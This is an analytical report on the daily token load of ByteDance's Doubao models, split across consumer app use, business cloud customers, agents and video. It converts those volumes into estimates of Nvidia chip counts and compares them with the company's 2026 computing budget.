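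The headline multiples are useful for that kind of check but add no evidence of growth. 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, compares 180 trillion daily tokens with the 120 billion of May 2024, and the 1,500-fold increase in the headline is the first figure divided by the second. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 2024 figure covered text, with images counted separately, whereas the 2026 total may include video tokens. CGTN (2026) rounds the starting figure down to 100 billion, which matters little, but also attributes all the tokens to the AI assistant, again confusing the app with the models.

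Daily and annual token figures are easy to mix up because they can be similar in size. Wallstreetcn gives Doubao's 120 trillion tokens and then IDC's 114.2 trillion for all of China's public clouds, but the first figure covers one day in 2026 and the second covers all of 2024. At the June 2026 rate of 180 trillion tokens a day, the Doubao models would process IDC's 2025 total of 1,944 trillion in 11 days.

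Treating a single month as typical of its year is a similar but less obvious mistake. Multiplying December 2025's 50 trillion tokens a day by 365 gives about 18,000 trillion for the year. If use rose smoothly between the published figures, the actual total was nearer 8,000 trillion. An estimate of ByteDance's 2025 electricity bill or income based on the December rate would therefore be more than twice as high as it should be. The December rate is better for estimating how many chips the company needed by the end of the year, since the chips have to handle the traffic at that time.

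## Estimating the load from consumers

Volcano Engine doesn't publish a token count for the Doubao app alone, so the load from consumers has to be estimated from the number of users and what they do in the app. The number of users is fairly well documented, but much less is known about how many tokens each person uses.

### The app's audience

Doubao had about 60 million monthly users in November 2024, according to industry estimates. By August 2025 it had 157 million and had overtaken its Chinese rival DeepSeek, according to Sacra's *Doubao as ByteDance's AI Moat*. Most later figures come from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that tracks mobile app use. They appear in Parameter for September 2025, 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026) for March 2026, TechNode (2026) for May and June, and iFeng Tech for September 2026.

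| Date | Users | Measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 60 million | Monthly | Industry estimate |
| August 2025 | 157 million | Monthly | Industry estimate |
| September 2025 | 172 million | Monthly | QuestMobile |
| December 2025 | Over 100 million | Daily | Press reports |
| March 2026 | 345 million | Monthly | QuestMobile |
| May 2026 | 382 million | Monthly | QuestMobile |
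| June 2026 | About 396 million | Monthly | QuestMobile |
| Mid-2026 | Over 200 million | Daily | LatePost |
| September 2026 | 419 million | Total without duplicates | QuestMobile |

Monthly users open an app at least once in a month, and daily users open it on a given day. In June 2026 Doubao had about half as many daily users as monthly users, so the average monthly user opened it on roughly 15 days out of 30. The number of daily users is the right figure to compare with daily tokens.

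Daily user counts can jump during a promotion, however. Nomura's *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026) cites QuestMobile data showing that a Lunar New Year campaign lifted Alibaba's chatbot Qwen from 5.7 million daily users in January to 38 million in February.

QuestMobile's numbers are outside estimates, and Nomura warns that mobile app trends may not match web trends. ByteDance can count use on every device, but it chooses which figures to release and when. The figure of 200 million daily active users comes from LatePost's reporting, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) repeated in September.

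The two kinds of figure can be compared for Doubao Work, ByteDance's newer AI product for office tasks. ByteDance claimed more than 8 million daily users in November 2026, according to Yicai's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期* (2026). QuestMobile counted 19.26 million monthly users across devices in October, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). The daily figure is about 40% of the monthly one, which is believable for an office tool, so the two are at least compatible.

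Monthly users of the Doubao app rose 2.3-fold between September 2025 and June 2026, while total daily tokens rose about sixfold. Most of the growth in tokens must therefore have come from heavier use per person or from outside the app.

QuestMobile's usage data are also evidence against a surge in ordinary chat. In September 2026, the average user opened Doubao 72.0 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1% and 7.8% from the previous quarter, iFeng Tech reports. Multiplying the number of opens per user by the number of users gives about 1 billion uses a day in both June and September, so the larger audience only offset the decline per person. DeepSeek's figures per user rose over the same period, which makes a general summer lull a less likely explanation. One possible cause of the decline is that Doubao removed its humanlike custom agents in July to comply with new rules.

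ByteDance also seems to regard chat as a more mature product. In September, TechNode reported that the company was halving a team of about 50 people who worked on Doubao's chat strategy and evaluation, though it was still improving the chat experience.

### What raises the tokens per user

A 100-token question with a 400-token answer uses 500 tokens. Several features of the app can multiply that:

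- **Reasoning.** By Volcano Engine's figures, the older deep-thinking mode wrote more than four times as many tokens as the low setting introduced in October 2025. Deep thinking improved results by 31% on average, according to datayuan. Businesses weigh that gain against the cost, but someone using a free chatbot doesn't pay it, so ByteDance has to decide how much reasoning to provide.
- **Web search.** The app adds text from web pages to the model's input. Five pages of 2,000 tokens each would add 10,000 tokens, or 20 times the original question and answer.
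- **Long conversations.** Because the model re-reads earlier messages at every turn, the tenth question in a conversation uses far more tokens than the first.
- **Voice and video calls.** In April 2026 ByteDance released Seeduplex, a voice model that lets Doubao listen while it speaks, according to DoNews. Such a model has to keep processing sound even when the user is silent. At an assumed 30 tokens per second, a ten-minute call would add 18,000 tokens of incoming audio. A video call would add camera images as well.
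- **Images.** A single request in Doubao produces four pictures to choose from, as a Tsinghua University Press guide to the app shows. It is unclear whether the token total includes them.
- **Video.** By Volcano Engine's billing formula, a five-second clip at 720p comes to 108,000 tokens.

A small minority of users can therefore account for most of the app's tokens.

### AI features inside other apps

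ByteDance also runs Doubao models inside products with their own audiences. Sacra describes Doubao as a layer across the company's apps that lets Douyin users chat or generate images, audio and video, and post the results to their feed. According to Zhang, Volcano Engine planned in June 2026 to add its new audio-generation model to Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng, and the Tomato fiction service.

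Rankings of chatbot apps miss the use of AI features built into other apps. QuestMobile counts these features separately from "AI-native" apps such as Doubao, according to TechNode. Parameter reports that built-in features, such as those in Douyin, reach far more people than the standalone apps. Someone who uses an AI effect in Douyin but never opens Doubao adds to ByteDance's load without being counted among Doubao's users.

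Douyin had 1.029 billion users in September 2026, nearly two and a half times as many as Doubao. But a large audience doesn't necessarily produce many tokens. If 100 million people each used a 1,000-token text feature once a day, they would add only 0.1 trillion tokens a day. If they each made one five-second video instead, they would add 10.8 trillion.

ByteDance could also be running models without any user request, for example to label or check every new post. That load would depend on the number of posts rather than the number of users. It is the least certain part of the consumer load because there are no published token figures for these products.

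### How much text chat could account for

The load from text chat in the Doubao app can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

daily tokens = daily users × exchanges per user × tokens per exchange

Doubao has about 200 million daily users. QuestMobile's figure of 1 billion uses a day works out to five per daily user. Each use lasts about 110 seconds on average, which leaves time for perhaps one to four questions and answers.

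The number of tokens per exchange has to be assumed. The low case below is a short question and answer with no added text. The middle case adds some conversation history and the hidden instructions that an app usually sends with each question. In the high case, every exchange includes a web search, long reasoning or a long history.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
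| Exchanges per user per day | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Tokens per exchange | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per day | 0.5 trillion | 4 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Share of June's 180 trillion | 0.3% | 2% | 22% |

The consumer load is probably closer to the middle case than the high one. Twenty exchanges a day would mean one every 28 seconds for the whole time people spend in the app, each involving a large amount of text. A more moderate change, adding 10,000 tokens of web pages to half of the exchanges in the middle case, gives 14 trillion tokens a day, or 8% of the total.

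QuestMobile's mobile data may miss people who work with long documents on a computer, but text chat would make up most of the total only if there were very many of these people or they were very heavy users.

Text chat may have made up a larger share of tokens when ByteDance was planning its 2026 budget. With 100 million daily users and the same assumptions, the middle case gives 2 trillion tokens a day, or 4% of the 50 trillion announced in December 2025, and the high case gives 40%.

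Chat's share of computing could also be higher than its share of tokens, because short chats contain less cached text than long agent tasks. So these results don't show that chat needs only 2% of the chips.

Agents can use far more tokens with far fewer users. Tencent announced in November 2026 that its office agent, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and used more than 100 trillion tokens a day, Yicai reports. That is about 10 million tokens per user a day, or 500 times the 20,000 in the middle case for Doubao. If Doubao Work's 8 million daily users each used as many, they would use about 80 trillion tokens a day. Doubao Work launched around August, so its usage is not in the June total, but it could add substantially to the next one.

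### The Spring Festival Gala

The clearest public example of a sudden consumer load is the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television broadcast, on 16 February 2026. Volcano Engine had become the gala's exclusive AI cloud partner in December. According to iTiger's *AI Takes Center Stage at Horse Year Gala with "Doubao" Cameo*, the company's models helped create stage visuals, its Ark platform supported viewers' use of the Doubao app, and the main challenge was peak computing demand.

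Cheng writes in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* that the gala's hosts repeatedly urged viewers to open Doubao and make New Year greetings or profile pictures. ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions, more than 50 million pictures and more than 100 million greetings. It also said its models peaked at 63.3 billion tokens a minute when a host started a second round of interaction.

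It is unclear what ByteDance counted as an interaction, or over what period. Cheng says the 1.9 billion interactions took place over the whole of New Year's Eve, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says they took place during the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours. If the shorter period is right and every interaction used the model, the average could not have been much above 10,000 tokens per interaction, because even the peak rate sustained for five hours would produce only 19 trillion tokens. The high assumption for an ordinary exchange is also 10,000 tokens, so it looks generous. But if some interactions were just taps on the screen, the requests that reached the model could have averaged more.

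ByteDance had handled far more requests at the 2021 Gala, when Douyin recorded 70.3 billion "red packet" (digital money gift) interactions, according to EqualOcean. But a Volcano Engine executive told reporters that a red packet request needed less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a trillion operations per second), while generating AI visuals could need about ten TOPS.

Cheng's article puts that difference at millions of times, but the executive's numbers only support a factor of at least 100,000. TOPS is also a rate, so the comparison depends on how long each request runs. If a picture and a red packet took the same time to process, the 50 million AI pictures alone would have needed about 70 times as much computing as all 70.3 billion red packets.

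### Peak and average load

A data centre needs enough chips for its busiest period, or some users will have to wait. It can't use quiet hours to generate answers to questions that people haven't asked yet. A service whose traffic in the busiest minute is three times its average needs about three times as many chips as one with the same daily token total and perfectly even traffic.

In June, usage of 180 trillion tokens a day averaged 125 billion a minute. If people used the models evenly for 16 hours and not at all for the other eight, the rate during those 16 hours would be 1.5 times the average, or about 188 billion a minute. An evening rush would make the peak higher. Volcano Engine hasn't published its normal daily peak, so any estimate of the chips needed has to assume one.

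The Gala figure is surprisingly low by this standard. A full day at 63.3 billion tokens a minute would total 91 trillion, only about 1.4 times the daily total reported in late December. The figure may cover only part of the traffic, or business use may have been unusually low on the holiday. Token counts may also understate the load from generating pictures. By the end of March, six weeks after the Gala, the Doubao models were averaging 83 billion tokens a minute, so if the Gala figure does cover all of them, normal growth quickly took average use well above that peak.

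A single night is unlikely to explain much of the 2026 chip budget. ByteDance could have made room for the Gala by pausing training or other work that could wait, which would be cheaper than buying chips for a few hours of use. It can also reduce everyday peaks by queueing video requests or running less urgent jobs overnight. Business use may even out the load further if it falls mostly in office hours and consumer use falls mostly in the evening.

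## Estimating the load from business customers

Business use is easier to estimate than consumer use, because customers pay for it and IDC publishes a market total every half-year. According to IDC's figures, outside customers accounted for only about an eighth of the Doubao models' tokens in 2025. Their share probably fell in the first half of 2026, although Volcano Engine's revenue from these customers grew about twelvefold in a year.

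### How Volcano Engine sells the models

Businesses use Doubao models over the internet instead of installing them. Their software sends each request to Ark, Volcano Engine's model platform, which returns an answer and records the tokens used. More than 1.1 million businesses and individuals were using the service in June 2026, according to 证券时报.

Paying by the token is still the norm, but IDC's analysis in 电子产品世界's *中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长* (2026) describes fast growth in reserved computing, payment by results, revenue sharing and subscriptions for programming tools. Cheng Zi writes in *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* that Volcano Engine has a savings plan that pools a customer's use of language and video models, so a discount earned on text can pay for experiments with video.

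The main buyers in 2025 were internet companies (games, entertainment and education), office software firms, consumer brands, and makers of cars, phones and smart glasses, according to IDC's article on that year's data. They used models for role-play characters, short dramas, marketing, search and document processing. The load varies widely between customers. An investment firm may use 2 million tokens at a time to summarise a few dozen contracts, while one education company used 200 billion a day at its busiest.

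By June 2026, Volcano Engine counted more than 700 million devices on which the Doubao models were available, including 7 million cars, 证券时报 reports. If each device made one 500-token request a day, the total would be 0.35 trillion tokens a day, only 0.2% of June's 180 trillion.

### How low prices raise volume

When Volcano Engine began selling the Doubao models in May 2024, it set prices 99.3% below the prevailing industry level, according to Cheng Zi. A customer could buy about 140 times as many tokens for the same money. At that price, a business can afford jobs it would not have paid for before, such as having a model read every customer-service call. Tan Dai similarly argued that lower costs "can give rise to more applications and expand the overall market".

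The company also made token use a core measure of its sales staff's performance, and it gave them several times as much credit for selling model access as for selling an equal amount of traditional cloud services.

Higher volume can reduce the cost of each token. Cheng Zi describes two techniques that Volcano Engine adopted early. One stores intermediate results, which makes cached input cheap. The other, prefill-decode disaggregation, separates reading the prompt from writing the answer and gives each job to the chips that suit it best. Both need complicated scheduling systems, which may cost more than they save when traffic is light. Scale also makes small gains worth pursuing. Raising server utilization by one percentage point is worth 100 machines in a fleet of 10,000 and 10,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

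A price cut can increase token use while the engineering behind it reduces the computing needed per token, so chip needs should have grown more slowly than the token count.

Competitors soon matched Volcano Engine's low prices, so price alone doesn't explain its lead. IDC found that cost ranked fifth among the factors affecting whether companies adopted large models, behind performance, compliance, answer quality and availability. The same article says that, over the previous two years, buyers almost always considered price first when choosing a supplier. Both can be true if companies first check that a model works well enough and then look for the cheapest one that does.

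By June 2026 Volcano Engine had stopped relying on ever-lower token prices. Zhang reports that Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, and that the Turbo version costs half as much. If Volcano Engine received 40% of the 3.07 billion yuan that IDC counted for the whole market, its customers paid an average of about 1.3 yuan per million tokens in 2025. The company's average for programming and agent work with the Pro model is 1.96 yuan, about 50% higher.

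When computing capacity ran short in early 2026, some competitors raised prices and Volcano Engine said it wouldn't, according to Cheng Zi. Volcano Engine doesn't seem to have been selling at a loss, at least before overheads. Its gross margin on model access was above 55% in the first half of the year, according to LatePost (晚点, 2026).

### Volcano Engine's share of the market

IDC's figures put Volcano Engine at close to half of all tokens on China's public clouds, but its share of revenue has been lower.

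| Period | Tokens on China's public clouds | Volcano Engine's share of tokens | Its share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 114 trillion | 46.4% | Not reported |
| First half of 2025 | 537 trillion | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| All of 2025 | 1,944 trillion | 49.5% | Over 40% |
| First half of 2026 | 2,858 trillion | Not reported | 45.1% |

Caixin Global (2025) describes the 49.2% as a share of the "public cloud LLM services market" without explaining that it is a share of tokens. The revenue share for the same period comes from AIX财经's *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？* (2026). Both shares cover a narrower market than AI cloud computing as a whole, where ByteDance had 14.7% in 2025, about half of Alibaba's 29.7%, according to 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026).

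IDC switched its headline ranking for the first half of 2026 from tokens to revenue, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. Volcano Engine still ranked first overall. It had only 10.2% of language-model revenue, however, behind Alibaba at 46.6% and the model developer Zhipu at 10.6%, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一*. AIX财经 estimates from these shares that nearly 90% of Volcano Engine's model revenue came from video and other non-language models.

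Volcano Engine also reports how many customers use more than a trillion tokens. It counted 100 in December 2025, 140 by early April 2026 and more than 200 in June. The first two counts are cumulative, TechNode reports, but the third covers customers that use a trillion tokens a year.

The change hardly affects the December count. Volcano Engine's public-cloud traffic in 2024 was only about 53 trillion tokens, so a customer that had passed a trillion by December 2025 had probably used most of those tokens in 2025. The difference mattered more by June 2026, because a customer that stopped using the models in January would stay in a cumulative count but could drop out of an annual one. "Annual" could also mean the past twelve months or a projection from recent use, and a projection would include more customers.

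Either way, the number of customers is a poor basis for estimating the load. If 200 customers each used exactly a trillion tokens a year, together they would use 0.55 trillion a day, or 0.3% of the June total. The real figure is higher because some customers are far above the threshold, but Volcano Engine doesn't publish how much they use.

### The split between outside customers and ByteDance

IDC's total for 2025 and Volcano Engine's share of it give the average daily use by outside customers:

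1,944 trillion × 49.5% ÷ 365 = 2.6 trillion tokens a day

Doubao averaged about 22 trillion tokens a day over the same year, based on the published figures. Outside customers therefore made up about 12% of the load. The other 19 trillion or so would have come from the Doubao app, ByteDance's other products and its own staff.

The share was probably even lower when ByteDance was planning its 2026 budget. IDC puts the whole market at 1.6 trillion tokens a day in January 2025 and 9.6 trillion at the end of December. Half of the December figure is 4.8 trillion, which is 8–10% of the 50 to 63 trillion reported for the Doubao models that month.

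This calculation depends on IDC leaving out ByteDance's own traffic. IDC defines its count as the tokens that businesses use by calling models through public-cloud platforms. Cheng Zi writes that the count excludes ByteDance's AI apps, such as Doubao and Jimeng, and internal use by Douyin and the company's workplace software, Lark.

There are still several ways for the estimate to be wrong:

- IDC covers the Chinese market, while the Doubao total may include customers abroad. Adding them would raise the outside share.
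- Volcano Engine also hosts other companies' models. If IDC includes that traffic and the Doubao total doesn't, the outside share is too high.
- IDC may simply have missed some business traffic. It would have to have missed about three-quarters of Volcano Engine's for outside customers to make up half of the load.
- The 22 trillion average assumes smooth growth between a handful of announcements.

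None of these seems likely to turn a minority into a majority. But use inside ByteDance's products can also be business use. A company that pays for Lark may use the Doubao models through it every day, and those tokens probably count as ByteDance's own. The 12% is therefore the share sold directly through the cloud, and the share used for work could be much larger.

### Whether the outside share rose in 2026

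IDC counted 2,858 trillion tokens across the market in the first half of 2026, or 15.8 trillion a day. The Doubao models averaged nearly 120 trillion a day over the same months, assuming use grew smoothly between the published figures. So even if Volcano Engine had served every business in China, outside customers would have accounted for about 13% of its load.

| Assumption for the first half of 2026 | Outside tokens per day | Share of the Doubao total |
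|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine served the whole market | 15.8 trillion | 13% |
| It kept its 2025 share of tokens, 49.5% | 7.8 trillion | 7% |
| Its tokens can be inferred from its revenue | 2–3 trillion | About 2% |

The last row starts from AIX财经's estimate that Volcano Engine earned about 510 million yuan from language models in the half-year. At 1.3 to 1.96 yuan per million tokens, that revenue would correspond to 1.4 to 2.2 trillion tokens a day. Customers' video adds at most 0.7 trillion. The row leaves out speech and image models, and its estimate would be too low if customers mostly bought cheaper models than Doubao 2.1 Pro.

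The middle row is probably the best guess, though the small share of language revenue suggests that Volcano Engine may have lost market share. If that row is right, outside use rose by about 4 trillion tokens a day from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the Doubao total rose by about 84 trillion. Business customers would then account for only about 5% of the growth.

IDC's 2026 count may be too low. Alibaba told investors that demand for tokens through its API in May and June was more than ten times that of the previous November and December, 钛媒体 reports. Alibaba had 28% of the market in 2025, so tenfold growth would bring it to over 20 trillion tokens a day, more than IDC's average for the entire market. Rapid growth late in the half-year could explain part of the gap. Alibaba's figure may also include customers abroad, or demand that it couldn't serve. If IDC missed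 half of the market, the middle estimate would double to about 13%, roughly the same as in 2025.

IDC's forecast doesn't help much with this estimate. In May it predicted 40,000 trillion tokens for 2026, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). The first half reached only 7% of that, so the second half would need to be 13 times as large as the first to meet the forecast. IDC either expected extraordinary growth or used a broader definition of token consumption for the forecast than for the count.

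### Why agents use so many tokens

Tan attributed the growth of early 2026 to AI agents and AI video. Agents are the better explanation for a very large token count because of how they work.

A chatbot usually answers a question in one call to the model, while an agent makes a series of calls. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, the software sends the model the request, instructions and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with a request to open a file. The software opens the file and sends everything back with its contents added, and the model's next reply is a request to run a test. This continues until the model's output signals that the job is done, and each call includes the full history of earlier calls.

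If the first call contains *S* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens to the history, the total input over *n* calls is:

total input = *S* × *n* + *a* × *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt and makes 100 calls, each adding 500 tokens written by the model and 1,500 tokens of results. If every call resends the full history, the task uses 10.9 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. That is as many as about 22,000 short chat exchanges of 500 tokens each. Doubling the task to 200 calls would nearly quadruple the total, to about 42 million. Agents can slow this growth by summarising or dropping old history, but those that run helpers in parallel build up a separate history for each helper.

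Almost all of the task's tokens are re-read text that can come from the cache, and only about 210,000 are new. At Doubao 2.1 Pro's list prices, the task would cost about 16 yuan with perfect caching and 67 yuan with none. The average with caching is 1.42 yuan per million tokens, not far from Volcano Engine's own figure of 1.96, so the example probably gives a fair picture of how agent traffic divides between new and cached text.

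About 16 million such tasks a day would use June's entire daily volume of 180 trillion tokens. That isn't many for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and ByteDance's own engineers could run some of them. 证券时报 reports that the company uses AI programming on a large scale internally. To take invented figures, if 50,000 employees each ran ten such tasks a day, they would use 5.5 trillion tokens, about twice what all outside customers used on an average day in 2025. A large internal load could therefore arise without any increase in chat.

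Volcano Engine's demonstrations involve longer tasks. In one that Zhang describes, a chip-design job, Doubao 2.1 Pro took nearly 18 hours and nine rounds of revision to produce 1,303 lines of code. The finished code would be only tens of thousands of tokens, so most of the work must have been reading, testing and rewriting. In another, a developer used more than 500 agents and over a thousand tool calls to build a 3D city.

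OpenClaw, an agent program that became popular in early 2026, brought this kind of use to more businesses. Around the time of the Spring Festival Gala, Volcano Engine launched ArkClaw, its own product based on OpenClaw, and released a database that stores agents' long-term memory, according to Cheng Zi. A salesperson at a cloud company told AIX财经 that OpenClaw and similar products had clearly increased demand for programming models. But many of those customers chose Zhipu's models, so not all of the added demand went to ByteDance.

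Doubao Work extends agents to ordinary office tasks. It breaks a job into steps, uses other software and can operate the user's computer with permission, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. ByteDance launched it on 25 August 2026, about a month after a reorganisation that brought Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine together to work on office products. Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* reports that ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, said in September that the company would put more resources into the enterprise market as agents became practical.

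Doubao Work could make the split between inside and outside use even less informative. Because it is a ByteDance app, IDC would presumably leave it out of its figures, even when the customer is a business. It is also unclear how many businesses will pay for it. The chief scientist of AInnovation, a Chinese enterprise AI company, told Yicai that Chinese companies haven't fully developed the habit of paying for software subscriptions.

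### What Seedance adds

Seedance matters much more to Volcano Engine's revenue than to its token count. According to IDC's analysis in 电子产品世界, advertisers, online retailers and makers of short dramas began using AI video in bulk in the first half of 2026, after Seedance 2.0 produced usable clips more often. Video brought in about 3.5 billion yuan, or 32.7% of all model-access revenue in China.

钛媒体 converts that revenue into tokens using Seedance 2.0's list prices, which are 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan when the customer supplies a video to edit. This gives 76 to 124 trillion tokens for the half-year, or 2.6–4.3% of IDC's total. Over 181 days, that averages 0.4 to 0.7 trillion a day for all video companies in China combined, less than 1% of the Doubao models' daily average. Discounts would raise the number of tokens, but only very deep ones would make video a large share of usage.

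Video may still take more computing than its token count suggests. 钛媒体 estimates that all other tokens sold for an average of 2.6 yuan per million, less than a tenth of Seedance's price. If computing per token rose in proportion to price, businesses' video would have needed as much computing as about 7 trillion ordinary tokens a day. The true figure is probably lower, because Volcano Engine has fewer strong competitors in video and can probably charge a higher margin on it.

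Customers also pay for clips they throw away. A 15-second clip at 720p costs about 14 yuan, so a studio that keeps one clip in five pays 70 yuan for each one it uses. The discarded clips take as much computing as the ones it keeps. A better model may reduce the tokens needed per usable clip but attract enough new customers to raise total token use.

That leaves video made in ByteDance's own apps, one of which, Jimeng, was overloaded. 钛媒体 reports that after the February holiday the games company 中手游 complained of often waiting more than three hours for a video, even with a membership costing 499 yuan a month. This is unusually direct evidence that ByteDance was short of computing power for its users. The complaint came after ByteDance had drawn up its 160 billion yuan plan, so the shortage is a better explanation for the later increases than for the original budget.

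## Converting tokens into chips and money

Long waits for Jimeng suggest that ByteDance was short of chips in early 2026, but they don't show how many it needed. A standard calculation from the token totals gives a rough estimate of 90,000 Nvidia H100 chips for December 2025, at 50 trillion tokens a day, and 320,000 for June 2026, at 180 trillion. Other reasonable assumptions make the June estimate about seven times smaller or six times larger, so it could be far from the roughly 340,000 chips that ByteDance's planned 160 billion yuan would buy, even though the two numbers are close.

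### The basic calculation

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter in use, or active parameter, by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so one token takes about twice as many operations as there are active parameters.

Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token to just a few of them. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) reports that the model Volcano Engine sells as Doubao 1.6 has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token.

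The number of chips is then:

chips = tokens per day × 2 × active parameters ÷ 86,400 ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation)

For 50 trillion tokens a day, the steps are:

1. One token takes 2 × 23 billion = 46 billion operations.
2. A day's tokens take 50 trillion × 46 billion = 2.3 × 10^24 operations.
3. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is 2.7 × 10^19 operations a second.
4. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the load needs 27,000 H100s at full speed.
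5. If the chips achieve 30% of that speed, it needs 90,000.

At 30% utilisation, each trillion daily tokens therefore takes about 1,800 H100s. This makes it easy to convert other totals.

ByteDance also needs spare capacity for busy hours. The next table shows the effect of lower utilisation and of building for twice the average load.

| Assumption | H100s for 50 trillion tokens a day | H100s for 180 trillion tokens a day |
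|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 27,000 | 97,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 90,000 | 320,000 |
| 30%, with capacity for twice the average load | 180,000 | 650,000 |
| 10% utilisation | 270,000 | 970,000 |
| 10%, with capacity for twice the average load | 540,000 | 1.9 million |

Doubling may be too much. On one day in early 2025, DeepSeek used 278 servers at its busiest, only 23% more than its average of 227.

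The size of the model matters just as much, because doubling the active parameters would double every number in the table. ByteDance doesn't appear to have published the size of Doubao 2.1. Smaller versions need less computing, but Volcano Engine doesn't publish how much traffic they handle. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to relate each token to the text before it, which becomes significant in very long documents and agent tasks.

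### What the 2026 budget would buy

The 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) has to pay for whole data centres, so the price per chip should include buildings, power equipment and networking. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one Chinese site, which ByteDance may be using, cost $8.4 billion for 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about $68,000 each. At that price, $23 billion would buy about 340,000 H100-equivalents.

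ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives nearly the same price per chip using a different method. It estimates the cost of a hypothetical 400-megawatt data centre in China with about 236,000 H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. Hardware comes to $13.8 billion and construction to $2.4 billion, which together is about $69,000 per chip. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumes that its site uses Huawei chips.

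The chips could also be much cheaper than in ChinaTalk's estimate, which uses a price of $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, or about $56,000 per chip. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance expected to pay about $20,000 per chip. At that price, the 85 billion yuan set aside for processors would buy about 610,000 H200s, if ByteDance could get them.

So the budget is about the right size for a company buying chips to serve Doubao. This makes the usual explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that usage caused the spending, because buying the same chips to train models would cost the same.

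The match between 320,000 and 340,000 also means less than it seems to, because it compares the whole load in June with one year's purchases. The first-half increase of about 117 trillion tokens a day would need only 210,000 H100s at 30% utilisation. If use reached 300 to 405 trillion tokens a day by December, the full-year increase would need about 425,000 to 615,000 H100s.

Estimates that start from the budget vary even more. At 30% utilisation with no spare capacity, 340,000 H100s could handle an extra 190 trillion tokens a day. At 10% utilisation, with capacity for twice the average load, they could handle only about 31 trillion, which is less than two months of growth at the pace of early 2026.

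### What share of its peak speed a chip achieves

Many published "utilisation" figures can't go into the formula, because they measure how much of the time chips are busy instead of how much arithmetic they do. *Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes HeteroScale, the system ByteDance uses to assign chips to its models. For one chat service, the paper reports "GPU utilization" of 76% for chips that read prompts and 82% for chips that write answers. But this measure counts a chip as busy even while it waits for data from memory, and for the chips that write answers, it stays high even when there is little traffic. ChinaTalk's figure of about 40% for inference, which it uses to estimate electricity costs, isn't a share of peak arithmetic either.

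A better method is to calculate from the number of tokens that a chip processed. The best public data are for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which have 37 billion active parameters and so need about 74 billion operations per token.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces figures DeepSeek published for one day of its own service. The service handled 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek calculated the cost as $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour, which is about 1,800 H800s running all day. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak arithmetic speed.

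LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test in which developers of the open-source serving program SGLang ran a DeepSeek model on 96 H100s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tests the same kind of model with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, and publishes the results in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*.

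| Measurement | Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, all tokens (Analytics Vidhya) | H800 | 4,950 | 37% |
| DeepSeek's service, without cached tokens | H800 | 2,770 | 21% |
| Reading prompts (LMSYS) | H100 | 6,540 | 49% |
| Writing answers (LMSYS) | H100 | 2,790 | 21% |
| 50 tokens a second for each user (SemiAnalysis) | H200 | 982 | 7% |
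| Highest throughput (SemiAnalysis) | H200 | 2,965 | 22% |
| 50 tokens a second for each user (SemiAnalysis) | H100 | 74 | 0.6% |
| Highest throughput (SemiAnalysis) | H100 | 1,376 | 10% |

These systems do much of their arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high. The shares would be half as large if measured against that peak. The formula gives the same number of chips with either peak, as long as the utilisation is measured at the same precision.

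The H100 probably does so badly in SemiAnalysis's test because it has too little memory. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, while a server with eight H100s has 640.

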